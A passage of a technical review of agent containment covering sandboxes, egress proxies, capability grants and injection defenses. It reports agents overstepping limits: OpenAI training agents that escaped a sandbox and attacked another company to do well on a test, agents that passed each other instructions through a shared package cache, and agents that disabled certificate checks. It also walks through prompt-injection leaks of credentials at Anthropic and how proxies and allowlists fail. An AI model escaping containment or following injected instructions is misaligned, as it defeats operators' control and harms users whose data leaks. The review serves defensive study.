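Defenders of sandboxing can answer that OpenAI's sandbox was a bad one. Keirstead, a critic, told The Stack that the agents should have had to request packages from an outside operator, who would put them in a read-only location. Keirstead also questioned why OpenAI had left any way out, when high-security tests commonly use hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. Keirstead saw no sign that anyone was monitoring the environment. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, quoted by Willison (2026), thought an openly available model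 from 2025 could have managed a similar escape, and that the incident would surprise only people who had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were sound. The agents also ran code on Modal, a company that rents out sandboxes. Modal's technical chief said that a customer had left an access point open to anyone and that Modal's isolation had held.

On this view, the remedy is better engineering, and OpenAI's response partly fits that. The company stopped giving models in frontier training live internet access and resumed that training on 1 October.

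The argument against relying on container boundaries is that agents can pass instructions to each other without breaking out of a sandbox, through channels they need to be useful. In a passage that Willison reproduces, Green points out that agents in separate sandboxes during training runs left instructions for each other in a shared package cache, and that these instructions changed what the recipients did. If personal assistants did the same through email, chat and shared documents, the instructions could spread as a worm, with a message taking over one agent and that agent passing it on to others.

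CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, points out that a sandbox determines whether an agent can reach a resource, but not what it may do there. Its example is an agent that had permission to call a gym's booking service and could act on anyone's reservations. A stronger container would not have helped, because the agent stayed inside its container.

The two sides mostly have different kinds of work in mind. A training run can proceed without the internet, so an operator can remove nearly every channel and rely on the boundary, provided the boundary is small and up to date. An assistant that reads and sends mail needs outside access. A sandbox still limits the damage to the machine the assistant runs on, but other controls have to govern what the assistant sends and whose authority it uses.

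### From human attackers to agents

Nearly all the older evidence on containers comes from exploits that people wrote, but the evidence about the software's structure applies to any attacker. A blocked system call is blocked whoever makes it, and gVisor makes a flaw in the host's file handling as hard for an agent to reach as for a person. The ranking of the three boundaries should therefore also hold for agents, because it depends on how much code each boundary exposes.

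The success rate of 4 in 37 may not hold for AI agents, because it came from ready-made exploits that nobody adapted after they failed. Dinaburg's agent abandoned approaches that didn't work, read source code and research papers, and built its own exploits. Virtual machine escapes were rare partly because they took scarce experts a long time to develop, and anyone who had one was unlikely to use it on a developer's laptop. An agent that can produce one in half a day makes such attacks more likely. It may also need little motive, since the agents at OpenAI attacked another company to do well on a test.

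Agents also act too fast for defences that rely on someone noticing. Docker's *17,600 Actions* describes about 17,600 actions in four and a half days and recommends containing agents at machine speed. Docker has an interest in this advice because it sells container software, but OpenAI's slow response to the messages on its package server also supports it.

Most agents are less capable attackers than GPT-5.6-Cyber, and most of their harmful actions are mistakes. An ordinary container with sensible settings remains a strong defence against these mistakes, because an agent that deletes the wrong directory will not look for a flaw in the hypervisor. Such a container may not hold against an agent that is both skilled and determined.

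Agents can also use the same skill to help remove flaws. The Hacker News reports that OpenAI's red-team agents found a critical flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression library, and that developers have released fixes. Whether this favours defenders depends on how quickly fixes reach the machines that run agents. In Dinaburg's second case, developers had already fixed both bugs that let the agent escape, but Debian had not yet delivered either fix to his computer.

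## Controlling network traffic

A container or microVM keeps the poisoned test away from the rest of the developer's laptop, but if the network is open, the test can still send out anything it can read. Cutting off the network would prevent that, but most agents have to reach at least their model provider, and many also need package registries, documentation or code repositories. So the operator needs a check that can distinguish fetching a package from leaking the cloud key.

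### What each check can read

At the level of system calls, the two actions can look identical, as Joos and Pradel noted. They differ more clearly the further a check can read into the traffic:

| Where the check looks | Fetching a package | Leaking the key |
|---|---|---|
| Connection call | A numeric address, port 443 | A numeric address, port 443 |
| Name lookup | The registry's domain | The unknown server's domain |
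| Proxy that does not decrypt | The registry's domain and the amount of data | The unknown server's domain and the amount of data |
| Proxy that decrypts | A request to read a package file | A request to submit data, with the key in its body |

Rules based on numeric addresses also go out of date. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on company servers, uses rules based on names because outside services change their addresses but keep their names. A name lookup is weak evidence on its own, since a program that already has an address can connect without one. If the planted lines sent the key to the package registry, the domain would be the same in both columns, and only a proxy that decrypts the traffic could tell the requests apart.

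### Setting up an egress proxy

An egress proxy is a server that all outgoing traffic must pass through and that can refuse it. Its rules don't affect traffic that goes around it, so the operator has to block direct connections first.

simedw (2026), in *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy*, describes three attempts to do this. The first set the environment variables that tell programs to use a proxy. Most programs follow them, but any program can ignore them and connect directly. The second put the agent on a Docker network with no route to the outside except through the proxy. Docker still answered name lookups there, and lookups can themselves carry data out. The third, which the company now uses, adds firewall rules that accept exactly one destination, the proxy's address and port. These rules also drop name lookups. IPv6, the newer form of internet addressing, is off altogether,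 because the firewall's rules for ordinary addresses don't apply to it.

The proxy should run outside the sandbox, where the agent's programs can't alter it. It should also look up names itself, because otherwise a permitted name could lead to a forbidden address, such as the internal one where a cloud machine can get temporary credentials. simedw's proxy rejects names that lead to private addresses and then connects only to the address it checked. Codex also rejects such names, but OpenAI calls this a best-effort check because Codex doesn't make sure it later connects to the address it checked. The name could point to a different address by then. Early system-call monitors had the same gap between check and use.

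Next, the operator lists the permitted domains and blocks all others. Ready-made lists tend to be long or broad. *Permission Denied* (2026), which tests coding agents under strict security settings, permits 205 domains, adapted from the default list for the web version of Claude Code. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a preset for the cloud version of Codex that includes domains as broad as `github.com`, `google.com` and `azure.com`. A list for one kind of work can be far shorter. In *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents in healthcare, the research and development agents may reach only the model provider, a code host and a task tracker.

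The operator then has to decide whether the proxy should decrypt traffic. Claude Code's built-in proxy doesn't decrypt it and relies on the hostname the program supplies. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to reach an unlisted host by supplying a permitted hostname. A decrypting proxy presents its own certificate in place of the website's, reads the request, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real server. This works only if the programs in the sandbox trust the proxy's certificate.

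The last step is to move credentials out of the sandbox. The agent's programs get a placeholder or nothing, and the proxy adds the real key to requests for the right destination. *Caging the Agents* reports that an audit found 12 keys in a shell start-up file, where any program the agent ran could have read them. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) tested keeping the key outside the sandbox. A request to GitHub succeeded under the user's identity, although the sandbox held no credential in its environment variables or in any of 12 likely file locations. All 16 probes had the expected result, but they checked the usual places and did not include a determined attack on the store that held the key. Cloudflare (2026) sells the same arrangement as part of its sandbox service.

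If the developer kept her cloud key in such a proxy, the planted lines could steal only a placeholder. They could still send requests to the cloud provider, though, and the proxy would add the key to those as well. The proxy therefore prevents theft of the key, but it prevents misuse during the run only if it also limits which requests it adds the key to.

### Two leaks at Anthropic

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, explains how the company limits three products. On claude.ai, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code uses an operating-system sandbox, which reduced permission prompts by 84%. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer, because its users often can't judge whether a shell command is safe. Two of the leaks Anthropic learned the most from happened over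 the network.

In a phishing exercise in February 2026, a researcher sent an employee what looked like a colleague's request for help, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary set-up steps with an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Its safeguards check for actions the user doesn't want, but here the user had entered the instruction. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped the leak, by keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach and refusing the connection. Even a simple list of allowed domains would have stopped it, provided the server wasn't on the list.

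The second leak went to a server on the list. Cowork needs Anthropic's API to work, so its proxy allowed that domain. An outside party reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could make Claude upload other files through the API to an attacker's account, using a key the attacker had supplied. The upload didn't break the virtual machine's isolation, and the proxy allowed it because the domain was on the list. A rule about domains can't distinguish between customers of the same service.

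Anthropic fixed this with a second proxy that decrypts traffic to Anthropic's interface. It passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch outside content. The new proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. A program that gained full control of the virtual machine might be able to tamper with the new proxy, which is a reason to keep the outer one as well.

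Anthropic now treats each domain on an allowlist as permission to do anything possible through that domain. It also draws a lesson about home-made software, because the proxy it wrote itself failed while the hypervisor, seccomp and gVisor proved dependable.

### Where a domain list falls short

The Cowork leak is one case of a general weakness: rules about destinations can't stop an agent from telling an approved service too much. A restaurant-booking service may need the user's name and the time, for example, but not a medical detail from the same calendar. Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) accept this limit in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, but still argue that the network is the right place to control agents, because a manipulated agent can't be relied on to block its own leaks. They propose adding rules about who may receive which kind of information and for what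 purpose. They have published the design but no test of it yet.

A rule can also cover more than the software enforces. In the experiments in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), the policy let an agent send its results to a particular server but forbade sending a secret there. The control checked only the destination, so it could not enforce the ban on sending the secret.

A permitted service may offer functions the operator didn't intend to allow. For example, a model provider's interface may include file storage and web search along with the model. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for testing coding agents in which a relay forwards only requests for the model's output by default. Without this restriction, an agent could store files for a later run to find, and its web searches would go out from the provider's servers without passing through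 the system's proxy. For other permitted sites, the proxy checks the destination but not what the agent does there, which the paper lists as a limitation.

### What decryption costs

Decrypting traffic would give those proxies the information they lack, but it causes practical problems. Programs written in different languages look for trusted certificates in different places, and simedw had to set five variables to cover them. A program that can't find the proxy's certificate reports an error, and the quickest fix is to turn off certificate checks. simedw found agents "very good at finding tempting fixes" and warns that this one can end up in the code they write, where it would leave the finished software vulnerable to impostors. Some programs accept only a particular certificate and won't work through a proxy that decrypts traffic.

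The proxy must also check that servers are genuine, because the programs behind it receive only the proxy's own certificate. *The Sorry State of TLS Security in Enterprise Interception Appliances* (Waked, Mannan and Youssef, 2018) reports tests of 13 products that companies used to inspect encrypted traffic. With default settings, four did not check servers' certificates, so anyone on the route could have posed as any website. Three used signing keys generated in advance, which an attacker could extract from another copy of the product. Nine stored their private keys unencrypted. These products date from 2017 and 2018, so current ones may differ, but an operator should test a new proxy for the same faults. *Passive, Transparent, and Selective TLS Decryption for Network Security Monitoring* (2021) found overwhelming agreement among researchers that such interception makes connections less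 secure.

A decrypting proxy also reduces privacy because it can read everything the agent sends and receives, which for an office assistant may include private mail and customer records. Access to this data and the stored credentials makes the proxy a valuable target. The proxy is also connected to both the sandbox and the internet, so an agent that takes it over can use it to escape the sandbox.

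The package server in the OpenAI incident was in that position. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the server had internet access so that it could download packages, and the agents used it to send other requests. OpenAI has since added network controls meant to prevent the takeover of one supporting service from giving access, by itself, to the internet or other internal networks. Houlamy and colleagues similarly use firewall rules on the host to stop their proxy and relay, even when controlled by an agent, from reaching the host or private networks.

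Operators can reduce these drawbacks by decrypting traffic only where a rule depends on the content, as Anthropic's second proxy does. The proxy doesn't need to decrypt requests to the model, because Claude Code can send them to it unencrypted, and it can add the key before passing them on. For other services, Anthropic suggests a tool that hands the request to a program outside the sandbox, which logs in and contacts the service.

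### Leaks inside allowed requests

A proxy that decrypts traffic can search each request for the text of the cloud key. This catches careless leaks, but a program can evade the search by encoding or encrypting the key first. *Towards Quantification of Network-Based Information Leaks via HTTP* (Borders and Prakash, 2008) proposed limiting how much information could leave instead of searching for secrets.

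Most of what a browser sends is predictable. It repeats the same headers, follows links the server supplied and returns values the server set earlier. Borders and Prakash subtract the predictable part and count only what the sender could have chosen. For instance, following one of n links on a page can convey at most log₂(n) bits, so a choice among 64 links conveys no more than 6 bits. If a request differs from the one they expect, they count the changes needed to turn the expected request into the actual one.

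In tests on six half-hour browsing sessions, the method narrowed the data that could have carried a leak from 619,661 bytes to 37,218 for webmail requests, and from 108,565 bytes to 351 for blog reading. It did not measure information hidden in the timing of requests.

A cloud key is usually a few dozen characters long, so even 351 bytes would be enough to hold one. Size limits are therefore better at stopping an agent from copying out a whole repository than at protecting a key. Limits on traffic to the model provider also have to be loose, since a coding agent routinely sends the provider entire files.

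Another option is to allow only HTTP methods meant for reading. Codex's cloud version can limit requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which blocks ordinary uploads. But the sender chooses the text of the web address, so a read request can still carry a short secret to whoever runs the server. A read request can also change data if the server is set up to allow it. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026) describes agents that were restricted to read requests but could still write to a public wiki, because the wiki's software accepted changes sent as read requests.

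Rules written for each destination are more precise. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training a model, decrypts each request and compares its host, path and method with an ordered list of rules. Presets cover the common package registries, and the proxy refuses any request that no rule allows. It returns the reason at once, so the program fails instead of waiting for a response. Operators can test a policy in a mode that only logs what it would have blocked. They can also use a broader policy during set-up and switch to the agent's own policy before the agent runs its first command.

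With such rules, the developer could let her agent download packages from a registry but not publish any, so the planted lines couldn't upload the key there in a new package. She would still need to know what the agent can get through each permitted path. In some of the *Avalon-M1* tasks, the permitted server for Go packages also supplied later versions of the project the agent was working on, which could contain the solution. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* also recommends requiring approval when a sandbox needs the internet.

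How much these limits help depends on what the operator wants to protect. A key is short enough to fit into almost any permitted request, so the best protection is to keep it outside the sandbox. The agent needs source code inside the sandbox to work on it, but a large repository is much harder to send out unnoticed through a few size-limited routes.

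## Granting capabilities instead of filtering actions

Keeping the cloud key in a proxy works because a program can't leak a key it doesn't have. The same reasoning applies to everything else an agent might reach. Most of the checks described so far try to block harmful actions by an agent that has all the developer's rights. An operator can instead start the agent with no rights and grant only those its task needs. The operator then has to decide which rights to grant instead of judging whether each action is harmful.

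### References that carry their own rights

The idea dates from 1966, when two researchers at MIT described how a computer shared by many users could keep their programs apart. Each running computation had a list of capabilities. A capability pointed to one object, such as a block of memory, and specified what the computation could do with it, for example read it or write to it. Programs referred to an object by its position in the list, so they could not name an object that wasn't there. The operating system kept the list, so a program could not invent an entry.

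Most systems instead attach an access list to each resource, naming the users who may use it. In the matrix of programs and resources that Butler Lampson described in 1971, an access list is a column and a capability list is a row. Miller, Yee and Shapiro argue in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003) that programs make requests differently under each, so the two are not equivalent even though they seem to hold the same information. With access lists, a program names a resource, for instance by its path, and the system separately checks whether the program's user has rights to it. A capability both names the resource and grants the right to use it.

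Miller and colleagues use the term ambient authority for rights that a program exercises without selecting them. The poisoned test relies on such rights to delete the file in the home directory without presenting any credential. Access lists also tend to name user accounts, because processes come and go too quickly to keep a list of them up to date. The system therefore treats the agent, the test runner and the developer's text editor as the developer. A capability list can belong to a single process, so two test runs started from the same account can have different rights.

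### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the company had given it the right to write to any file there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the right to write there, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

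Checking the file name would not have solved the problem. Users had good reasons to send output to other directories, so the compiler couldn't refuse those. Programmers wrote the output code before the system directory had its name, and some users might legitimately write to that directory. Refusing only the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its own rights and its user's, but some programs needed more than two sources of authority. The rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen logical operators.

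In a capability system, the compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply one for the output file instead of a file name. A user with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability for it, and so could not supply one. Lecture slides also called *The Confused Deputy* show how to do this on Unix. A separate launcher with limited rights opens the output file and passes the open file to the compiler.

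Prompt injection is similar, in that the agent has the user's rights but follows instructions in a stranger's text. Capabilities don't fully solve this because, as Miller and colleagues point out, a deputy still has to keep track of which authority is for which purpose. A compiler can do so by keeping its two capabilities in separate variables, but a language model reads the user's request and the stranger's text in one context, and the stranger's text may lead it to use the wrong capability. The main benefit of capabilities for agents is therefore that a manipulated model has less authority to misuse.

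### Revocation and confinement

An owner can grant access that can be withdrawn later by handing out a capability for a go-between, a method Redell described in 1974. Suppose Alice wants to give Bob temporary access to a file. She creates a small forwarding program, gives Bob a capability for the forwarder, and keeps another that can switch it off. Bob uses the forwarder as if it were the file. Once Alice switches it off, Bob's capability is useless, as is any copy he has passed on. Miller and colleagues use this method to answer critics who argued that nobody could take back a capability once a program had it. They accept that this is literally true, but reply that the owner can still cut off access through the go-between.

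Critics also argued that capabilities would spread beyond anyone's control. In 1984 Boebert described a computer with a public and a secret level. A public-level program has a capability to write to a public file and stores that capability in it. A secret-level program, which may read public files, retrieves the capability and can then copy secrets into the public file. Miller and colleagues reply that this attack works only if programs can store capabilities as ordinary data, which nearly all capability systems prevent. Those systems also let a program pass a capability only to programs it can already reach, so an operator can confine a group of programs by not connecting them to any others.

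Frantz (2015), in a mailing-list post also titled *Capability Myths Demolished*, quotes Jerry Leichter's complaint that the paper "cheats a bit" by answering objections with extensions to the model. The complaint is weak for revocation, since the forwarder is an ordinary program and not an extension. Miller and Shapiro similarly argue in *Paradigm Regained* that the supposed proofs against capabilities considered only who held which rights and overlooked what programs could do with them. But the paper's answer on confinement depends on the design. Miller and colleagues agree that the objections about revocation and confinement are both correct for capabilities that work like copyable keys.

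Many agents carry such keys as access tokens that are plain strings. A model that can read a token can copy it into an email, and whoever receives the email may be able to use it. A reference held by the kernel is safer because the number a process uses for it is meaningless outside that process.

### Capsicum, step by step

Unix already has something close to a capability, the file descriptor. When a program opens a file, the kernel returns this number, and the program uses it for later reads and writes. A program can't gain new access by guessing numbers, because the kernel looks each one up in that process's own table. But descriptors grant broad rights. For example, a program with a read-only descriptor may still be able to change the file's permissions.

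Three years after Watson broke Systrace and the other system-call wrappers, Watson, Anderson and colleagues, in *Capsicum* (2010), turned descriptors into full capabilities on FreeBSD, a Unix-like operating system. A launcher can confine a program as follows:

1. The launcher, which still has the user's rights, opens each file or directory the program will need.
2. It calls `cap_new` with the descriptor and a set of rights, chosen from about 60. The kernel returns a new descriptor with only those rights. If the original descriptor was already limited, the new rights must be a subset of its rights.
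3. The launcher closes every descriptor that the program should not inherit.
4. The new process calls `cap_enter`. From then on, neither it nor any process it starts can use global names such as file paths, process numbers and network addresses. No later call can undo this.
5. The program opens files relative to a directory descriptor. If descriptor 4 stands for `/lib`, the program can open `libc.so.7` through it, but not `/etc/passwd` or `../etc/passwd`.
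6. If the program needs something else later, the launcher can send it another descriptor through a local socket.

Capsicum refuses any path that contains `..`, even if it leads back into the permitted directory. Otherwise two cooperating programs could escape that directory by rearranging directories while the kernel was checking a path. Watson and colleagues put the capability check in the one kernel function that turns a descriptor number into an open file, so that no use of a capability could bypass it. They also changed that function so that the compiler would report any caller that did not specify the rights it needed.

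Using capabilities slows programs only slightly. System calls that use them take a few percent longer, and the compression program gzip took an extra 2.4 milliseconds per run, regardless of file size. Programmers have to adapt their software, because even starting another program normally requires a file path. Confining the network tool tcpdump took about ten lines of code, and confining Google's Chromium browser took about 100.

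Hardy had warned that adding capabilities to a conventional system could combine the disadvantages of both, and wanted capabilities to be the system's foundation. Watson and colleagues combined the two so that developers could convert one program at a time. Hardy's concern largely disappears inside the sandbox because a process there can no longer use paths, but it still applies to the launcher, which keeps all the user's rights.

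### The test run with one directory handle

If the harness started the developer's tests this way, the test process would receive a handle (a capability for an open file or directory) to the project, with the right to read, create, change and delete files there. It would also receive a directory for temporary files and a read-only handle to Python's libraries, but no handle to the home directory and no network connection. `pytest` expects to open files by path, so someone would first have to adapt it or add software that translates paths into handles.

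The kernel stops the planted lines from deleting the developer's file because the process can't use the file's path. The project handle doesn't give access to the file either, since the file is outside that directory. The lines can't read the cloud key for the same reason, and they have no connection to send it over.

As with read-only mounts and Landlock, disguising the deletion doesn't help an attacker, because the process has no handle to the file however the code is written. Handles differ mainly in what happens when the developer forgets something. The default sandboxes of Codex and Claude Code leave most of the disk readable, so a process may be able to read the key unless she remembers to exclude it. If she forgets to grant a handle, the process can't reach that resource, and she will probably find out when a test fails.

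The agent's other tools need the same treatment. If the harness's file editor accepts any path and opens it with the developer's rights, the agent can use it to overwrite a file that the tests can't reach. The editor is then a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler.

### Narrowing a token before handing it on

Kernel handles work only within one machine. An agent that delegates to an agent on another machine usually gives it a signed token. *CAPMAS* (2026) points out that nobody can change the contents of the widely used JSON Web Token once it is signed, so an agent that needs help with project data has to pass on its whole token, even if that also gives access to personnel records. A server can issue a narrower token, but then the agent has to contact the server each time it delegates.

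CAPMAS instead uses Macaroons, tokens that a holder can restrict without contacting anyone. They rely on HMAC, a function that computes a short signature from a key and a message. The server starts the chain with a secret that only it knows, and each agent that delegates adds a restriction:

- s₀ = HMAC(root secret, token identifier)
- s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "projects only")
- s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "read only")

The first agent holds s₀. It adds the restriction to projects and passes on the token with s₁ as its signature. The second agent can narrow the token further by computing s₂, but it can't remove the first restriction, because it can't work out s₀ from s₁. When someone uses the token, the server recalculates the chain from the root secret and the listed restrictions, and accepts the token only if the final signature matches.

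Under *AgentCap* (2026), an agent can also lose rights after receiving them. Each delegating agent signs the token it passes on. Before accepting a token, the system follows the chain back to the original token and checks that every link has a valid signature, grants no more rights than the previous link, and has not been revoked. It repeats these checks each time, so revoking one link disables every token derived from it. That could also cut off an agent that several people share. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, which keeps a shared agent accessible while at least one independent chain of authorisation remains valid.

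### Capabilities in the agent's own code

In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) build capabilities into the language in which an agent writes its actions. With their system, TACIT, the agent submits short programs in a restricted form of Scala 3 instead of calling tools directly. A program can reach files only through an object that TACIT supplies for a particular directory. The compiler works out which capabilities each piece of code might use. Before anything runs, it rejects code that uses an undeclared capability or would keep the file object beyond the block for which TACIT granted it.

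TACIT also protects data that the agent needs to process but must not reveal. Suppose a user wants a summary of changes to some confidential contracts. The contracts arrive in a wrapper, and the agent's program can process their contents only with functions that hold no capabilities. Such functions can compare texts or pass them to a separate model that has no tools, but they can't write to a file or contact a server. The model that wrote the program never receives the contracts, so the protection should hold even if that model is hostile.

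Odersky and colleagues report that agents could write such code with no significant loss in task performance. The guarantee holds only if the compiler, TACIT's library and the software that runs the code are all correct. It also covers only the Scala code. If a permitted program starts `pytest`, nothing checks the Python code in the tests, so that process still needs a sandbox.

### Labels on data in CaMeL and FIDES

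Some agent systems use the words "capability" or "privilege" for other mechanisms. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", in 2025 as a defence against prompt injection. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that in CaMeL, one model receives only the user's request and writes a plan in restricted Python. An interpreter runs the plan and calls the tools. When a step reads an email or web page, a second model without tools extracts the information, and the interpreter stores it in a variable. Instructions hidden in an email can make that information wrong, but they can't add a step to the plan.

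Wrong information can still be harmful, for example if it supplies the address the agent sends a document to. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it, and checks these labels against a policy before each tool call. It calls the labels capabilities, but a capability in the older sense gives a program access to a resource, while these labels describe data.

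Fixing the plan in advance makes some tasks harder. The planning model has to write code that interprets a tool's output before it has seen any, so developers must document every tool's output format, according to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which presents a rival system, tested CaMeL on 16 banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants prompt injections in everyday tasks. CaMeL completed 37.5% of the tasks with its policies on. Turning them off roughly doubled that figure, but some injections then succeeded. The paper also identifies a gap in how CaMeL tracks untrusted data. After a plan fails, the model uses the error message to write a new one, which CaMeL treats as free of untrusted data.

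*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the model plan as it goes. FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. Combined data is untrusted if any piece of it is, and only people who may read every piece may read the result. If Ann, Bo and Cy may read one document and Bo, Cy and Di another, only Bo and Cy may read a summary of both. A policy can then forbid payments once the model has read untrusted text, or forbid an email unless every recipient may read its contents.

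Such a policy, applied strictly, could stop an agent from acting after it had read a single email. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text in variables. The model can forward three emails by passing just the variable's name to the messaging tool. If the next step depends on the text, a separate model can read it and answer a limited question, such as whether anyone has asked for a meeting, with a yes or no that leaves almost no room for an attacker's instructions.

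Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks. Without policies, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With policies, none succeeded against either, but the basic agent completed far fewer tasks when nobody was attacking it:

| Tasks completed | Basic agent, no policies | Basic agent, with policies | FIDES, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
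| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Part of the loss came from GPT-4o's difficulty with variables. With o1, an early reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Other failures were intended. For instance, several banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

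The perfect security result partly reflects how the researchers labelled the data. They marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a real operator has to label fields without knowing where an attack will appear. They also left the mechanism for limited answers out of these tests.

Neither CaMeL nor FIDES would stop the poisoned test run if its policy allowed the agent to run tests. Both check the call to `pytest`, but the planted lines run inside that call.

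### Rules on tool arguments in Progent

In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) describe a privilege control system that limits the tools an agent may call and the arguments it may give them. The system blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything untrusted, and proposes changes to them as the task develops.

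Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first, the rules allow only a search for that email. The list turns out to include summarising recent mail and posting the summary on Slack, so the model proposes rules for those tools. One of the emails then contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, and the model might propose a rule for that too. Progent compares the new rules P′ with the old rules P, using a solver that can prove or refute logical statements:

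A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Here A(P) is the set of tool calls that the rules P allow. If the statement is true, the new rules allow nothing that the old ones didn't, and they take effect automatically and at once. Otherwise they need approval, either from a person or through a setting chosen in advance.

With GPT-4o as both the agent and the author of the rules, 1.0% of the attacks in AgentDojo succeeded against Progent, compared with 39.9% without it. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate was 3.9% with Progent and 70.3% without. Task completion changed little. However, these tests approved every expansion of the rules automatically, which switches off the solver's protection. The results therefore mainly measure how well GPT-4o wrote the rules. The first rules alone reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed those rules and every later expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of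 the changes were expansions, so the reviewer had little to do.

Progent is closer to an allowlist with typed arguments than to a capability system, because its rules restrict calls without giving the agent a reference to the resource. It therefore has to intercept every call. One version runs as a proxy between the agent and its tool servers, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this version can't control tools built into the agent.

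### What a correct grant leaves open

An agent can still misuse a right that it needs. Given a writable handle to the project, the planted lines could delete its source code. Shi and colleagues exclude such attacks from Progent's scope and give the example of an attacker who tricks an agent into choosing the attacker's product from several valid options. An agent that may send email can also hide confidential data in a plausible message. Labels on data help in that case, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends combining them with a sandbox.

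A grant also can't be more precise than the tool it applies to. According to Pirch and colleagues, IronClaw, an agent designed for security, has only four broad permissions for its sandboxed tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends limiting which tools an agent can see, allowing a tool only when the current step needs it, and restricting the arguments the agent may use, how much output the model receives, and which rights a second agent gets. These limits achieve little if one of the tools is an unrestricted shell. In Shi and colleagues' comparison, a defence that could only allow or remove whole tools blocked more legitimate work than Progent and let more attacks through.

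Finally, it may be unclear at the start what a task will require. An agent asked to fix a bug may discover halfway through that it needs a new library, and therefore network access. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) points out that a single set of rights broad enough for all of an agent's tasks will often be too broad for any one of them, and that estimates for a particular task can be too narrow or too broad. If the grant is too narrow, the agent has to stop or ask for more. Users who approve nearly every permission prompt are unlikely to examine each request closely. Deriving the grant from the user's request is also risky, because a manipulated request can produce broader rights than the user intended.

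*Towards Elastic Least Privilege* also notes that agents often choose a powerful tool when a more limited one would do. An agent summarising the open issues in one code repository, for example, needs only two read-only tools for that repository. The paper proposes showing the planning model how much privilege each choice involves. This information could help a well-meaning agent request less, but a hostile one could ignore it, so the operator would still have to enforce the limits.

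## Previewing, staging and reversing effects

An agent that may write to a project can also delete the project's source code, so someone still has to judge each change. A list of deleted files is much easier to judge than the command `pytest`. An operator can find out what an action does in four ways:

| Method | What runs | Why the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Dry run by the tool | The tool, without its final step | The tool skips some steps, and the system may change before the real run |
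| Prediction by a model | Nothing | The model lacks facts about the machine and can't foresee timing or chance |
| Execution on a copy | The real command | The copy leaves out part of the system, and outside services may not really have answered |
| Execution with later undo | The real command, on the real system | The undo may restore less than the command changed |

### Dry runs

Kubernetes, which runs containers across groups of machines, offers two kinds of dry run. The client version only prints the request it would send. Kubernetes' *KEP-576* (2018) describes the server version, in which the server fills in default values, checks the request, merges it with what already exists and returns the result without saving it. An attempt to create something that already exists therefore fails in the dry run, as it would in a real run.

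The checks themselves can have side effects. For example, the check that enforces a quota also changes how much of the quota remains. Operators can add outside services that inspect or alter each request, and these might write to their own databases. Kubernetes therefore processes a dry run only if every such service has declared that the dry run will have no side effects, according to its *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019). Kubernetes also leaves randomly generated names and identifiers blank, because the real run would produce different ones.

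When Ansible, a tool for configuring servers, runs in check mode, modules that don't support previews do nothing and report nothing. A short list of changes can therefore mean that little would change or that Ansible previewed little of the work. Ansible's *Check Mode ("Dry Run")* calls the mode "just a simulation" and warns that it is less useful when a step depends on the result of an earlier command, since that command hasn't run.

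A preview can also list too many changes. Terraform, HashiCorp's tool for setting up cloud infrastructure, sometimes has to reread a value after changing something else. Terraform can't do this during planning, so it marks everything that depends on the value as a possible change. HashiCorp's *Inaccurate modifications in the Terraform plan* explains that some of these changes never happen.

Previews also go out of date. Terraform numbers each snapshot of its records and stores the number in a saved plan. Before applying the plan, Terraform compares that number with the latest snapshot's, as *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* describes. This catches changes made through Terraform since the plan was saved, but not changes made directly on a server.

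Dry runs suit a well-meaning agent that uses trusted tools. They offer little protection against hostile code, because the program that would do the damage also produces the preview. The malicious patch validator in Joos and Pradel's experiment could have reported anything in a dry run. Pytest can list a project's tests without running them, but it must first import the test files, which runs any code outside the test functions.

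### Predicting effects with a model

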